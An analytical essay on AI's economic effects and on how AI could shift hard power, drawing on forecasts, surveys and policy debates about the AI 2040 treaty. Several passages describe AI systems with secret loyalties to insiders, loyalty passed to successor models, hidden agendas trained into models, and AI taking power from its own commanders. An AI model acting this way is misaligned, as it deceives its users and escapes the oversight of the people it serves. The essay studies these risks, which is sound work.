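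This check is useful because it shows that the forecasters' dates aren't absurd. But revenue can't show that AI is general, because a normal technology can earn trillions too, as the oil industry does. Kokotajlo also doesn't expect the steepest trend, Anthropic's recent growth, to last. If it did, Anthropic's revenue would reach $10 trillion within two years.

Surveys of firms show slower change. The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and later asked whether they used it in any business function. More firms could answer yes to the broader question, so a chart that joins the two series exaggerates the speed of adoption. When the question stayed the same, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that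 pace, half of American firms would be using AI in about 2031.

The survey counts a firm that uses a chatbot to edit emails the same as one that uses AI agents to do its accounting. This helps explain how AI revenue could multiply while the number of firms using AI grew steadily. Much of the new revenue must have come from existing users spending more, or from consumers and foreign firms outside the survey.

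Large companies are further ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting that AI had any effect on their earnings stayed at 37%. Firms may have installed AI without yet reorganising around it, just as factory owners at first replaced steam engines with electric motors without reorganising their factories. Competition could also explain it. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs, they may all have to lower their prices, which passes the savings on to customers.

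In Epoch AI's podcast episode *AI in 2040*, which is separate from the scenario, a researcher says that AI seems to be spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks don't seem to exist in practice. That claim fits the revenue figures much better than it fits the earnings reported to McKinsey. A joke in the same episode is that economists would call a forecast of 10% annual growth by 2035 insanely high, while AI researchers would call it insanely low.

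### From code to finished software

Software should show the economic effects of AI first, because programmers adopted it so quickly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared several stages of software production and found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of releases rose by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

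The gap is about as large as the weak-links formula would predict. If coding had been about 36% of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast and leaving everything else the same would raise releases by 30%. Narayanan independently estimates coding's share at about a third. The match may be partly luck, since the 180% increase used here is the largest effect in the study, and writing more code isn't the same as finishing work faster. Still, the figures suggest that the other stages of software production are limiting the gains from AI.

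Flat downloads suggest that the value of code to users has grown much less than the amount of code. They don't show that the extra code is worthless. Users have limited time, so new programs may mostly compete for the same people, and a better program may replace an old one without adding to total downloads. Companies also write a lot of software for their own use that nobody downloads.

The forecasters can accept these results because they expect AI to take over the remaining stages within a few years, and releases should then start catching up with code. Someone who expects a slow transition should predict that the gap between code and releases will persist.

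### Jobs so far

The clearest sign of lost jobs is among young people. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an update of the "Canaries" study of jobs exposed to AI, found that employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. It did not find that AI was pushing people out of work across the economy.

The gap compares groups of workers and can arise just because firms hire fewer beginners, so it does not mean that employers dismissed 19% of these young workers. Hiring fewer beginners would make sense if AI were replacing knowledge learned from books more easily than knowledge learned on the job. Leaving a vacancy unfilled is also the cheapest way for a firm to adjust, since it requires no redundancy payments, and it attracts no attention.

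AI may not be the only cause. Most highly exposed jobs involve sitting at a computer, so people can often do them from home. Senior staff who work remotely find it harder to train beginners, so even without AI, their firm may prefer to hire someone experienced and cut back on young recruits. Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing jobs that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how easily people can do them at home. If the gap were equally large in both groups, remote work could not explain much of it.

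Announcements of layoffs are even less reliable. Narayanan says that he and Kapoor examined cases where software companies blamed AI for cutting staff, and that in every one the company was under financial pressure and AI was a convenient excuse. But companies that are short of money are also the most likely to look for jobs that AI can do, so financial pressure doesn't rule out AI as a cause.

A shortage of entry-level jobs would be a problem on both views. Narayanan and Kapoor want experienced people to supervise AI, but the supervisors of 2040 will need somewhere to learn what good work looks like. If firms keep saving money by hiring fewer beginners, eventually nobody may be qualified to check AI's work.

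Economists don't generally expect employment to come close to ending soon. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, summarises a survey in which economists gave a 47% chance that the world of 2030 would most closely match a scenario of moderate AI progress. Even in that scenario, AI can finish coding tasks that take a person five days, manage complex business roles and run semi-autonomous laboratories. If progress were rapid instead, the economists still thought that retraining workers would be worthwhile and would add about 2.8 million Americans to the labour force, which implies that there would still be jobs to train for.

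### What would tell the two views apart

Much of the news of the next two years will fit both views. Kokotajlo expects engineers to still have jobs in 2028, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI companies to sell much more AI by then. Rising revenue, impressive demonstrations, a few badly hit occupations, slow growth in overall productivity, or a recession that employers blamed on AI would therefore do little to show which view is right.

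The gap between the amount of code written and the number of finished products is more informative. If AI were removing the weak links in software development, releases and the number of people using them would start rising almost as fast as the amount of code, without firms hiring more people to test and deliver it. The decisive evidence would be a change in how much human time each finished product takes. If that time stopped falling while AI kept getting better at coding, the last tenth of the work would be proving as hard to automate as Narayanan expects.

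New firms could provide early evidence of how fast work will be automated. If an insurance company with 50 employees and thousands of AI agents began taking customers from rivals that employ 10,000 people, the rivals' slow adaptation would do little to protect their employees' jobs. If such companies kept failing, or had to hire like their rivals as they grew, this would support the view that the obstacles lie in the work itself, the law or customers' demands, and not just in the habits of established firms.

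What happens to experienced workers matters more than what happens to beginners. On the normal-technology view, a claims handler or accountant who loses tasks to AI should usually find other work within a few years, often checking or directing AI, at a comparable wage. If AI can also do the new tasks, people who lose their jobs will lose their next ones more quickly, and employment will fall even while output rises. If employment and output both fell, that would look more like an ordinary recession.

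Production of robotic arms and electricity would be better evidence of how fast physical work is being automated than the number of humanoid robots, which can double many times and still be too small to matter. If factories were becoming able to build other factories, output of established industrial equipment would start doubling every year or two instead of every eight years, and electricity production would then speed up too.

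Economic growth would be the last indicator to change, but the hardest to explain away. To reach the 85% that *AI 2040* forecasts by 2032–33, growth would probably have to pass 10% by about 2031, even with the slowdown in Plan A. Growth of 3% or 4% in 2031 would be a great success for a normal technology, but it would put that forecast years behind schedule unless governments had restricted AI much more tightly than Plan A does.

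## Could ordinary people's hard power fall to zero?

In *AI 2040*, most Americans live on a dividend from the state after AI takes their jobs. They could live well on it, but they would have no work to withhold and would pay little tax. Some writers fear that such people would eventually lose their rights too, because governments would have no practical reason to respect those rights. Butterick argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI could wear down democracy in this way without malfunctioning and without anyone intending harm.

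### The argument

Rulers have always needed workers to produce what the state taxes, officials to carry out its decisions, and soldiers and police to enforce them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that even dictators depend on others, which spreads power through society. People a ruler needs can bargain by refusing to cooperate. In 1917, soldiers in the Russian capital joined the protesters their officers had ordered them to put down, and the tsar abdicated within days.

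Refusal works only if the ruler can't easily replace the people who refuse. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government found other commanders, and the army crushed the protests.

AI and robots could make everyone as replaceable as that general. A strike would no longer stop production, and a mutiny would no longer disarm the state. People might keep their legal rights, but nobody could force the government to obey a court, so those rights would depend on the goodwill of whoever commanded the machines.

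Kokotajlo makes a version of this argument in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He says that people's political power formally comes from their votes, but in practice also from their money, their freedom to move abroad and what they contribute to the economy and the military. If people become "mouths to feed", governments will have much less incentive to care about them. Once superintelligences command a robot army, he says, "the actual hard power is no longer with the uniformed police and armed services". He thinks AI is still very far from being able to do this, but could get there in a couple of years on its current path.

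*The window for political revolution is closing soon* argues that after AGI, the chance of overthrowing an unjust government "goes to zero", because perhaps no number of people could overwhelm it. In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, Borretti adds that a government could assign a superhuman intelligence analyst to every citizen, and that AI able to fight wars could also fight civil wars.

Mass unemployment would hurt the government as well as the unemployed, because much of its revenue comes from taxing workers. According to Butterick, the United States got 48% of its revenue from income taxes in 2023 and another 36% from payroll taxes. Some of the income tax falls on investments, but most of this money depends on people having jobs. Until the government could raise as much from AI companies, it would have a strong reason to keep people in work or to tax AI heavily, and voters would still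 have some leverage over which it chose.

### How people could lose power gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of the mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because economies and governments cannot function without people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. As AI takes over the work, workers no longer receive most of the income and so have less to spend.

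This could happen without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate because their rivals are automating, AI administrators are cheaper, and a machine that works as intended doesn't take bribes or build its own following. Each decision can be sensible, and services may improve. Companies that profit from AI can also spend some of the money lobbying against limits on it.

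Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). A government that gets its income from oil has less reason to educate its people or keep them healthy, because it doesn't depend on their work. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get theirs from AI to lose interest in people for the same reason. They worry mainly about what powerful people would do, while Kulveit and colleagues think humanity as a whole, including the powerful, could lose control to AI. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes individuals more useful instead of replacing them, and they want stronger democratic institutions.

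The state could respond by sharing out the wealth, as it does in *AI 2040*. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who live on a dividend would no longer have economic leverage over the state, which could pressure them by threatening to stop the payments.

Some critics accept much of the prediction but find it less alarming. They compare humanity with the European aristocracy, which lost influence during the Industrial Revolution. Many aristocrats still became better off because the whole economy grew. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* notes a similar difference in judgement between Kulveit and the writer Matthew Barnett, who also expected AI and robots to take over nearly all production and people to hand over power while keeping their titles.

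The comparison with aristocrats offers limited comfort, because a group that loses its power can still prosper but no longer controls whether it does. Aristocrats kept their estates where the people who replaced them in power chose to respect property. In Russia after 1917, the new government took nearly everything they had.

Other critics doubt that people would let it happen. If AI systems told the truth and had no property rights of their own, company owners and the politicians in charge would see the bad effects and could change course. The usual reply is that people understand climate change well and have still done too little about it. The criticism is stronger against Kulveit and colleagues than against Drago and Laine, because owners and politicians who stayed in control of AI might well protect themselves but not necessarily everyone else.

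Another objection to the comparison with oil is that oil states sell to foreigners who have incomes, whereas AI companies would run out of customers if nobody had a job. Losing those customers would slow the process, but companies and governments could still sell chips, power stations and weapons to one another. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that grows quickly in this way while producing less and less of what people want.

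### Whose hard power

The argument is usually about citizens and their own government, but weaker countries could also lose hard power to stronger ones, and humanity could lose it to AI. Each could happen without the others. For example, a government might gain total power over its citizens even as it falls behind other countries.

Kokotajlo uses Russia to illustrate the danger between countries. If American companies with superintelligence took most Russian jobs, Vladimir Putin could not count on the American government to support his people. He would still have nuclear weapons, but he might fear that AI would find a defence against them within months. Kokotajlo worries that a leader in this position would go to war while he still had hard power.

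Nuclear weapons gave a few governments far more destructive power than anyone before them, yet their leaders still needed taxpayers, soldiers and police. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo says that a president can't become a dictator by threatening to bomb his own cities. He thinks superintelligence would be different because it would be just as useful in domestic politics. The same is true of much weaker systems, since a robot that can guard a border can also protect a ruler from his own citizens.

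Rivalry between countries gives them a reason to automate their armies even if no leader wants to escape public control. Vision of Humanity summarises the analyst Urbanski's argument that countries increasingly need machines that can fight because they are short of people to serve. China's population may shrink by 250 million by 2050, Russia has had about 1.4 million soldiers killed or wounded in Ukraine, and Germany struggles to find enough volunteers. Palladium's *War by Other Means* argues that automation is already moving political power from the public to the companies that make the machines.

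Governments are still far from being able to fight without soldiers. Two and a half years into the war with Russia, Responsible Statecraft reported that Ukraine was requiring men aged 25 to 60 to register for possible conscription, and that recruiters in Odesa were pulling men off buses. Many Ukrainians went into hiding. Ukraine has used drones on a huge scale, so its need for conscripts suggests that drones have so far supplemented soldiers more than replaced them.

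A ruler who replaces soldiers with AI comes to depend on the AI. Borretti expects the few people giving the orders to lose power to their own machines sooner or later. If he is right, automating the army would only temporarily free a ruler from needing his people's support.

### A smaller share and an absolute loss

Suppose machine forces start out exactly as strong as human ones and double every year, while the human forces stay the same.

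| Year | Human forces | Machine forces | Human share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 11% |
| 5 | 1 | 32 | 3% |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 | 0.1% |

After ten years people have about a thousandth of the total force, though no one has become weaker. That share matters if humans and machines fight each other, but much less if thousands of owners control the machines and keep one another in check, or if people only want to defend something that nobody would sacrifice much to take.

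Workers' power to withhold their work can fall in absolute terms, even if they are as strong and skilled as ever. If a dock strike cost a country £50 million a day and replacements took 30 days to train, the dockworkers could threaten £1.5 billion of damage. If robots could take over within an hour, the same strike would cost about £2 million, over 99% less.

It also follows that a small group can keep a great deal of power. If the robots at the port broke down every week and only 50 technicians could repair them, those technicians could still close the port by refusing to work. The weak links that limit economic growth therefore protect some people's hard power too. But an employer or a ruler can afford to pay 50 people very well, so the technicians' leverage may do little for anyone else.

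Ordinary people's hard power is unlikely to fall to exactly zero, since they could still cut cables or set fire to warehouses. The strongest objection to the whole argument is that, because of this kind of resistance, no number of robots can make a hostile country safe to exploit unless its rulers are willing to kill or expel its people. American forces won most of their battles in Iraq and Afghanistan but found it far harder to govern, because insurgents could keep attacking and disappearing among the population.

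One reply is that an occupier usually needs the local population to run the economy, but a ruler whose robots worked the mines would have to secure only the mines. Another is that some past rulers have been willing to kill on that scale, and reluctant soldiers were one of the few obstacles. Neither reply shows that guarding mines, power lines and data centres against millions of angry people would be cheap. Insurgents could also build drones, and if attacking stayed cheaper than defending, automation might even help the insurgents.

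People can bargain if they can cause a ruler more trouble than meeting their demands would. A very rich machine economy could feed and house everyone with a tiny fraction of its output, so even a weak threat might secure a comfortable dividend. A ruler would give up far more by granting the right to remove the government, so people would probably lose their political voice well before their living standards.

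Kulveit and colleagues draw a related distinction between relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but have less and less influence, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI outbids them for land and energy. The second is much worse, but people who had already lost influence might be unable to prevent it.

### What history shows

Changes in who could vote have sometimes followed changes in who did the fighting. Athens relied on its citizens to fight as heavy infantry and row its warships, and it let them vote, though they were only about 10–20% of residents. In medieval Europe, where armoured horsemen dominated warfare, aristocrats held most political power. Guns later favoured large armies of ordinary men.

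The timing does not fit well with the theory that ordinary people gained political rights because rulers needed them as soldiers. Infantry with longbows, pikes and guns had ended the dominance of knights by about 1500, but most European men could not vote until the nineteenth or twentieth century. Mass armies also fought for autocrats such as Napoleon and Stalin. A ruler who needs millions of soldiers has to feed and motivate them, but he can motivate them through nationalism or fear instead of granting them rights.

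The evidence on voting rights is also mixed. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for labour, taxes and military service. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after conscripting millions of them. Yet New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments educated their workers and the countries became democracies about two generations later. China has educated hundreds of millions of workers but has not become a democracy. These cases suggest that people gain bargaining power when the state needs them, but that this doesn't determine what they get.

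None of these examples shows what happens when a state stops needing people. The United States is a partial one. It ended conscription in 1973 and Americans kept their votes, so rights can outlast one of the conditions that may have helped create them, at least for half a century. But the government still needed volunteers for the army and taxes from nearly everyone.

Oil-rich states are a closer comparison because their governments can do without much of their citizens' labour. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is badly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens receive public jobs and generous services. These citizens have little say in who governs them, and foreigners with even fewer rights do much of the work. The two countries are therefore evidence that a state with its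 own income may deny people power, but not that it will leave them poor.

Norway is the most hopeful case. It was a stable democracy long before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that countries could cope with sudden wealth from AI if they already had strong institutions. But Norway still needed its people to pay taxes, work in other industries and serve in the police and army. The Saudi king also needs human guards. No oil state has been able to automate its security forces, so AI may allow worse outcomes than even the worst of these states has seen.

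### The normal-technology answer

Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their original essay, so their answer has to come mainly from what they wrote about other fields. They expect people and organisations to keep control of AI and to adopt it slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. Policing is one such field, because a robot officer could shoot the wrong person. If they are right, voters would have decades to decide which jobs in the police, courts and army must stay human, and who should own the machines. For example, voters could choose to give every citizen shares in AI companies.

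This is plausible for the police in a democracy, where voters can punish a government for a robot's mistake. It is less plausible for armies, because competition in war can push commanders to accept risks that no hospital would, and the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. Kokotajlo says Claude is already helping to fight the war in Iran. This shows that armies can adopt a new AI system quickly, though not that it is replacing soldiers.

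Votes, courts and shares may depend on hard power. A president who loses an election leaves office partly because soldiers and officials would stop obeying him if he stayed. A share certificate has value only if a court can enforce it. *Extreme power concentration* argues that political power is largely a product of economic, military and ideological power, though it also calls politics one of the classic ways of redistributing power. Borretti thinks a democracy that no longer needed its voters would survive mostly by inertia.

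The reply has some merit, but it understates the power of law. Soldiers in a democracy could already ignore the voters and take what they wanted, but they usually don't, because most of them believe in the constitution and expect their colleagues to obey it. Engineers could in principle build machines that refuse unlawful orders more reliably than frightened young soldiers do. Law would then still constrain a government that citizens could not defeat in battle.

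Much would depend on who could change the machines' instructions. A ruler who wants to turn a human army against the public has to persuade thousands of people, any of whom can warn others, but he might need only a few engineers to do the same with machines. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, therefore argues that new laws won't be enough without stronger oversight and enforcement, and wants to use AI to provide both. *Position* proposes that governments tax AI now, while they still have a reason to care what workers think. Both proposals depend on people acting before they lose their power, so they would be much easier to carry out if Narayanan and Kapoor were right that AI will change society slowly.

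### Which steps need superintelligence

| Step | What it would take |
|---|---|
| The state no longer needs taxes on wages | Cheap AI that does most paid work, and profits that the state can tax |
| Strikes stop working | Reliable AI and robots that can take over quickly, one industry at a time |
| Soldiers and police can no longer block orders | Dependable machines for surveillance, arrests and holding ground |
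| No revolt can succeed | A very large advantage in force and surveillance, but perhaps not superintelligence |
| One country can disarm its nuclear-armed rivals | Probably superintelligence, which might still fail |
| AI takes power from its own commanders | AI that can outwit them, or commanders who depend on AI they can't check |

The first three steps require cheap, reliable automation, but not AI smarter than people. The argument about citizens and their own state therefore doesn't depend on superintelligence arriving in 2030. If AI spreads over several decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the same problem could still arise later. Lee's doubts about near-omnipotent AI don't answer the argument either, because a government doesn't need AI that powerful to break a strike.

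Robots' ability and reliability may be a bigger obstacle to replacing police and soldiers than their number. Even on the slower of Epoch AI's two trends, manufacturers would make more than twice as many humanoid robots in 2032 as there are American police and active-duty troops. But a robot that can carry boxes in a warehouse can't necessarily arrest someone in a crowd, and robots would need to do that reliably for years before a ruler could safely dismiss the police.

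Superintelligence matters most to the claim that resistance would be hopeless. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that whoever controlled a superintelligence could defeat any opposition, even if a democracy had built it and it did exactly what it was told. The essay considers whether slow progress could prevent this, since each new system might be too weak to overpower all the copies of the one before. This would help ordinary people only if they controlled many of those copies, which the essay doubts, because the best models need supercomputers and their developers have strong reasons not to give them away.

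With weaker AI, a government could stop needing most workers long before it could do without police. Police officers would then have much of the hard power that other citizens had lost. They might use it to protect their families and neighbours, or to demand a larger dividend from the government in exchange for their loyalty.

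## Will control of AI be concentrated in a few hands?

Once machines can do the work of soldiers and officials, power belongs to whoever controls the machines. Thousands of companies in dozens of countries might own AI systems of similar strength, so none could easily dominate the rest. Or one company or government might own systems so much better that nobody could resist it. The forecasters think a fast takeoff would probably produce a single dominant owner. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about the kind of power that large companies and states have gained from earlier technologies, and think emergency measures against superintelligence could add to it.

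### How a lead of months could become decisive

Suppose one AI company stays six months ahead of its nearest rival, so the rival's best system is always as good as the leader's was six months earlier. The faster both companies improve, the larger the gap in capability. If capability doubles every D months, a lead of L months makes the leader's system 2^(L/D) times as capable.

| Time for capability to double | Advantage from a six-month lead |
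|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

Capability has no single unit, so it may help to compare how much research each company's AI can do. If the leader is six months ahead and its rival's AI does the work of 1,000 researchers, the leader's AI does the work of about 1,400 when capability doubles every year, and 64,000 when it doubles every month. The rival can still compete against 1,400 by cutting its prices or specialising, but probably not against 64,000. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, published in Planned Obsolescence, a METR employee similarly warns that a small initial lead could quickly become an overwhelming advantage if capabilities rise steeply enough.

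Such an advantage might not last. Suppose each company's AI doubles in capability every month but stops after ten doublings because it has reached the limit of the company's chips. If a rival starts six months after the leader, the gap grows to 64-fold in the first six months, stays there for four months and disappears over the next six. The leader would have 16 months to turn a temporary lead into lasting power, and for most of that time its advantage would be much smaller than 64-fold. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly capability brings power, which is disputed.

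Power could also become concentrated when the race is close, even though rivalry should keep it dispersed. *Extreme power concentration* imagines an American company, Apex AI, whose systems match human scientists at AI research in 2029. Its competitors, including some in China, begin their own intelligence explosions within months. The American government fears that China will overtake it, so it merges all the country's AI development into one project.

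Outsiders may not know how far ahead a company is, because companies use their best systems themselves before they sell them. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts, for example, came from a model it had not released. If a company holds each model back for three months, its own AI will be about 1.2 times as capable as the AI its customers use if capability doubles yearly, and eight times as capable if it doubles monthly.

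The company also decides what its AI values and whom it obeys. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, points out that developers have to train these traits into a model and can hide some of them by not publishing how they did it. It alleges that xAI and Google appear to have put hidden agendas into their models on occasion. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. The incident shows that one insider can change how a widely used system behaves. But users noticed almost at once, so it is weak evidence that a more carefully hidden agenda could stay secret.

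### AI-enabled coups

In a 2025 study for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only him. A few people inside an AI company could build systems that seem to serve their users but secretly serve someone else. If those systems design their own successors, they could pass this loyalty on. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. The group might then take power by force, or weaken elections and courts until nobody could remove it.

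Exclusive access to much better AI requires a large lead, so it is mainly a danger in a fast takeoff. But a president who wants obedient robots could buy them from a company whose competitors sell equally good ones, as long as his opponents have no comparable force. The danger from AI with open or secret loyalties could therefore arise even if AI developed slowly and in many companies.

In the *AI 2027* ending where the companies slow down, they make superintelligence obedient, but a small committee of government officials and company leaders controls it. Ordinary people survive and become rich, but nobody outside the committee can overrule its decisions. The forecasters therefore treat concentration of power as a separate problem from alignment, because a company could solve alignment completely and still be just as much of a threat to the rest of the world.

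### The power of ordinary monopolies

On the normal-technology view, control of AI could become concentrated without an intelligence explosion. A hospital that runs its records, appointments and billing through one company's AI has to retrain its staff and rebuild its systems before it can switch to another company's. That lets the company raise its prices, and it may use the money to buy competitors. Its shareholders gain much more than the clerks whose work it automates. Governments can buy the same AI to watch journalists or decide who should receive welfare payments.

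Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI for their own ends than about AI seizing power. They mention terrorism, cyberwarfare and attempts to undermine democracy, but they think the most common problem will be businesses using AI in ways that increase inequality. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* repeats the institute's earlier conclusion that AI is fundamentally about the concentration of power in large technology companies.

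Competition law has dealt with such companies before, but slowly. Standard Oil refined most of America's oil from about 1880, but the Supreme Court did not order its break-up until 1911. Competition law could also work on AI companies if AI takes decades to change the economy. It would not work against a company that went from a small lead to a 64-fold advantage in half a year, because the company would have that advantage before the first court hearing.

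Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restricting who may build or possess powerful AI, in order to prevent misuse, could make monopoly worse. They call this policy "nonproliferation", by analogy with nuclear weapons. To enforce it, governments would have to license developers, track chips and stop people from publishing models. Large companies could afford the lawyers and inspections, but many small ones could not. The remaining companies would face less competition, and a flaw in one of their models could affect every bank, hospital and ministry that relied on it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make powerful AI widely available and strengthen society's defences against its misuse.

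Concentration of control is a serious drawback of any licensing scheme, but how much it should count depends on what the AI can do. Few people would want every laboratory to have smallpox just to prevent one laboratory from controlling it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* argues that models anyone can download prevent concentration of power, but that societies need robust defences to manage the risk of misuse.

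### Leads, chips and access so far

The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average. In July the blogger 1a3orn, a critic of *AI 2040*, put America's lead at perhaps eight months. Chinese companies now make many of the best open-weight models, so America's lead over China is also a rough guide to how far open models lag.

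These short lags support Narayanan and Kapoor, because no company has been able to keep a new capability to itself for long. But the estimates compare only released models, and the lag behind companies' unreleased models must be longer. An eight-month lag also becomes a larger gap in capability as progress speeds up. The gap is 1.6-fold when capability doubles yearly and 256-fold when it doubles monthly. Companies can also stop publishing their models if they need the revenue or their governments object.

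The lead has also moved between companies. In METR's series of time horizons, OpenAI was ahead in 2023, Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI again in August and Anthropic again in November. So far no company has kept the lead, which is good evidence against the view that today's systems already give their owner a runaway advantage. It is weaker evidence about the forecasters' view, because they expect the advantage to appear only when AI takes over most of the research. The competition has also been between very few companies.

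Computing power is more concentrated than knowledge. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimated that private companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. About three quarters of the total was in the United States and 15% in China, and the largest machine belonged to xAI. These shares are approximate because the researchers could find data on only a fraction of the world's machines. Both views predict that AI would reward whoever can afford the most chips. But this concentration makes open-weight models less reassuring, since a small firm may be able to run a hundred copies of one while a large company runs a million.

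Access to the strongest models is becoming less equal. Limits such as those on GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities are there for good reasons, but they leave a company to decide who may use what. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, criticises Anthropic for a decision about access that it later reversed. He thinks many AI company leaders are thoughtful, but he objects to their assumption that the choice was theirs, rather than to what they chose. His complaint fits Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about restrictions. The forecasters can use the same facts as evidence that the best AI will reach insiders first.

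### Why the *AI 2040* authors think their treaty would disperse power

Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments would inspect each other's data centres and limit how fast AI improves. Critics see this as a huge transfer of power to two governments. Plan A argues that it would do the opposite, mainly because AI companies would have to publish nearly all their research, including code and experimental results. The models would stay locked in data centres, but anyone could pay to run experiments on them with the same access as the company's own researchers.

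*AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that its plan would spread power. Rivals could copy the leader's methods, and slower progress would give them time to catch up, so more companies in more countries would have AI of similar quality. Companies would then have to compete by giving customers what they want, including firmer control over the AI they use. If one government used AI for propaganda, its citizens might get the truth from AI made elsewhere. Judges, legislators and the public could also check whether a regulator had punished a company for dangerous research or for its politics.

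The authors guess that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under this policy, compared with 14% if researchers had to live and work inside sealed data centres. They admit that the leaks would help secret projects, but accept this because they worry more about bad regulation.

Experience with current rules supports the case for publication. When METR assessed the risks at several AI companies, it had to justify each question in advance, the companies' lawyers and press staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove anything from the published report. Planned Obsolescence reports that during one exercise, only one METR employee was allowed to know what was happening for three weeks, and he had to hide this from his own manager in meetings. A friend of the author compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked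 doors, without seeing the blueprints.

Publication might not expose every secret loyalty, though. Plan A says publication "basically kills this threat", but someone could hide a loyalty in the training data, most of which would remain in a database that no human could view. In the discussion under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the plan's defenders conceded that only AI systems could fully audit this data. People would then have to trust the auditing AI. Independently built auditors from rival countries would make a conspiracy much harder, but people still couldn't inspect all the data themselves.

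### Why critics think it would gather power in governments

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that the plan focuses too much on the danger from companies and too little on the danger from states. He argues that governments, more often than businesses, made past horrors possible. The plan would give governments equipment for monitoring data centres and the ability to shut down most AI training, and he thinks its checks are designed to catch countries that break the agreement, not governments that abuse it. In his view, moving power from companies to the state only changes who holds it.

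*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the American government already has most of this power. A president can use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to take control of an AI company. He can also ruin it by using export controls to block its models. At present he can do this without showing the public his evidence. The paper says the monitoring equipment would let the public and foreign governments see what the American government can already see, and that companies would stay in private hands.

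One reader replied that a president who tried to take over a company today would use up a lot of political capital and might lose in court. This difference matters because a government that has to fight for each use of a power will use it less than one that already has inspectors inside the company. A defender of Plan A conceded in the same discussion that it involves governments more than the status quo does, and that this is a downside for anyone who expects governments to behave badly.

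1a3orn's main worry is surveillance. In the world of *AI 2040*, people use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, so a government that could read what people ask their AI would know almost everything. Under the plan, some AI services would keep no records, but 1a3orn calculates from the plan's limits that these could use at most the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The equivalent of another 100 million could run with partial protection, and 100 billion with none. If every limit were reached, only about a millionth of the computing power would offer full privacy. The plan also bans new open-weight models, so people couldn't avoid surveillance by running them on their own machines.

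1a3orn also points out that the two countries have detailed ways to punish each other for breaking the deal on AI development, but none for breaking the promise of privacy. Two governments that both wanted to read their citizens' messages could drop that promise and keep the rest of the deal.

The authors reply that governments would have even more scope for surveillance if the race continued, because fewer companies and countries would have the best AI and the public would see less of how it worked. One of them added that the plan would still work reasonably well if it dropped the ban on open-weight models and exempted many more chips from record-keeping. This suggests that the parts most dangerous to privacy are not essential to slowing AI down. But the authors included the ban because misuse would be easier without it.

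Naam goes further and calls the plan "a recipe for authoritarianism", though he accepts that it is meant to do the opposite. Zvi replies that free countries already impose heavy restrictions, such as those during the Covid pandemic, without becoming dictatorships. But free countries lifted most of their pandemic restrictions within a few years, whereas Plan A would last a decade and end with AI taking over many decisions. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* draws a more useful distinction between what a rule forbids and what governments do to enforce it. A ban on cocaine affects few people directly, but it has led to unannounced police raids and street searches. Inspectors can watch a few hundred enormous data centres without entering anyone's home. The danger would grow if small computers became powerful enough to train dangerous AI, because enforcement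 would have to reach many more people.

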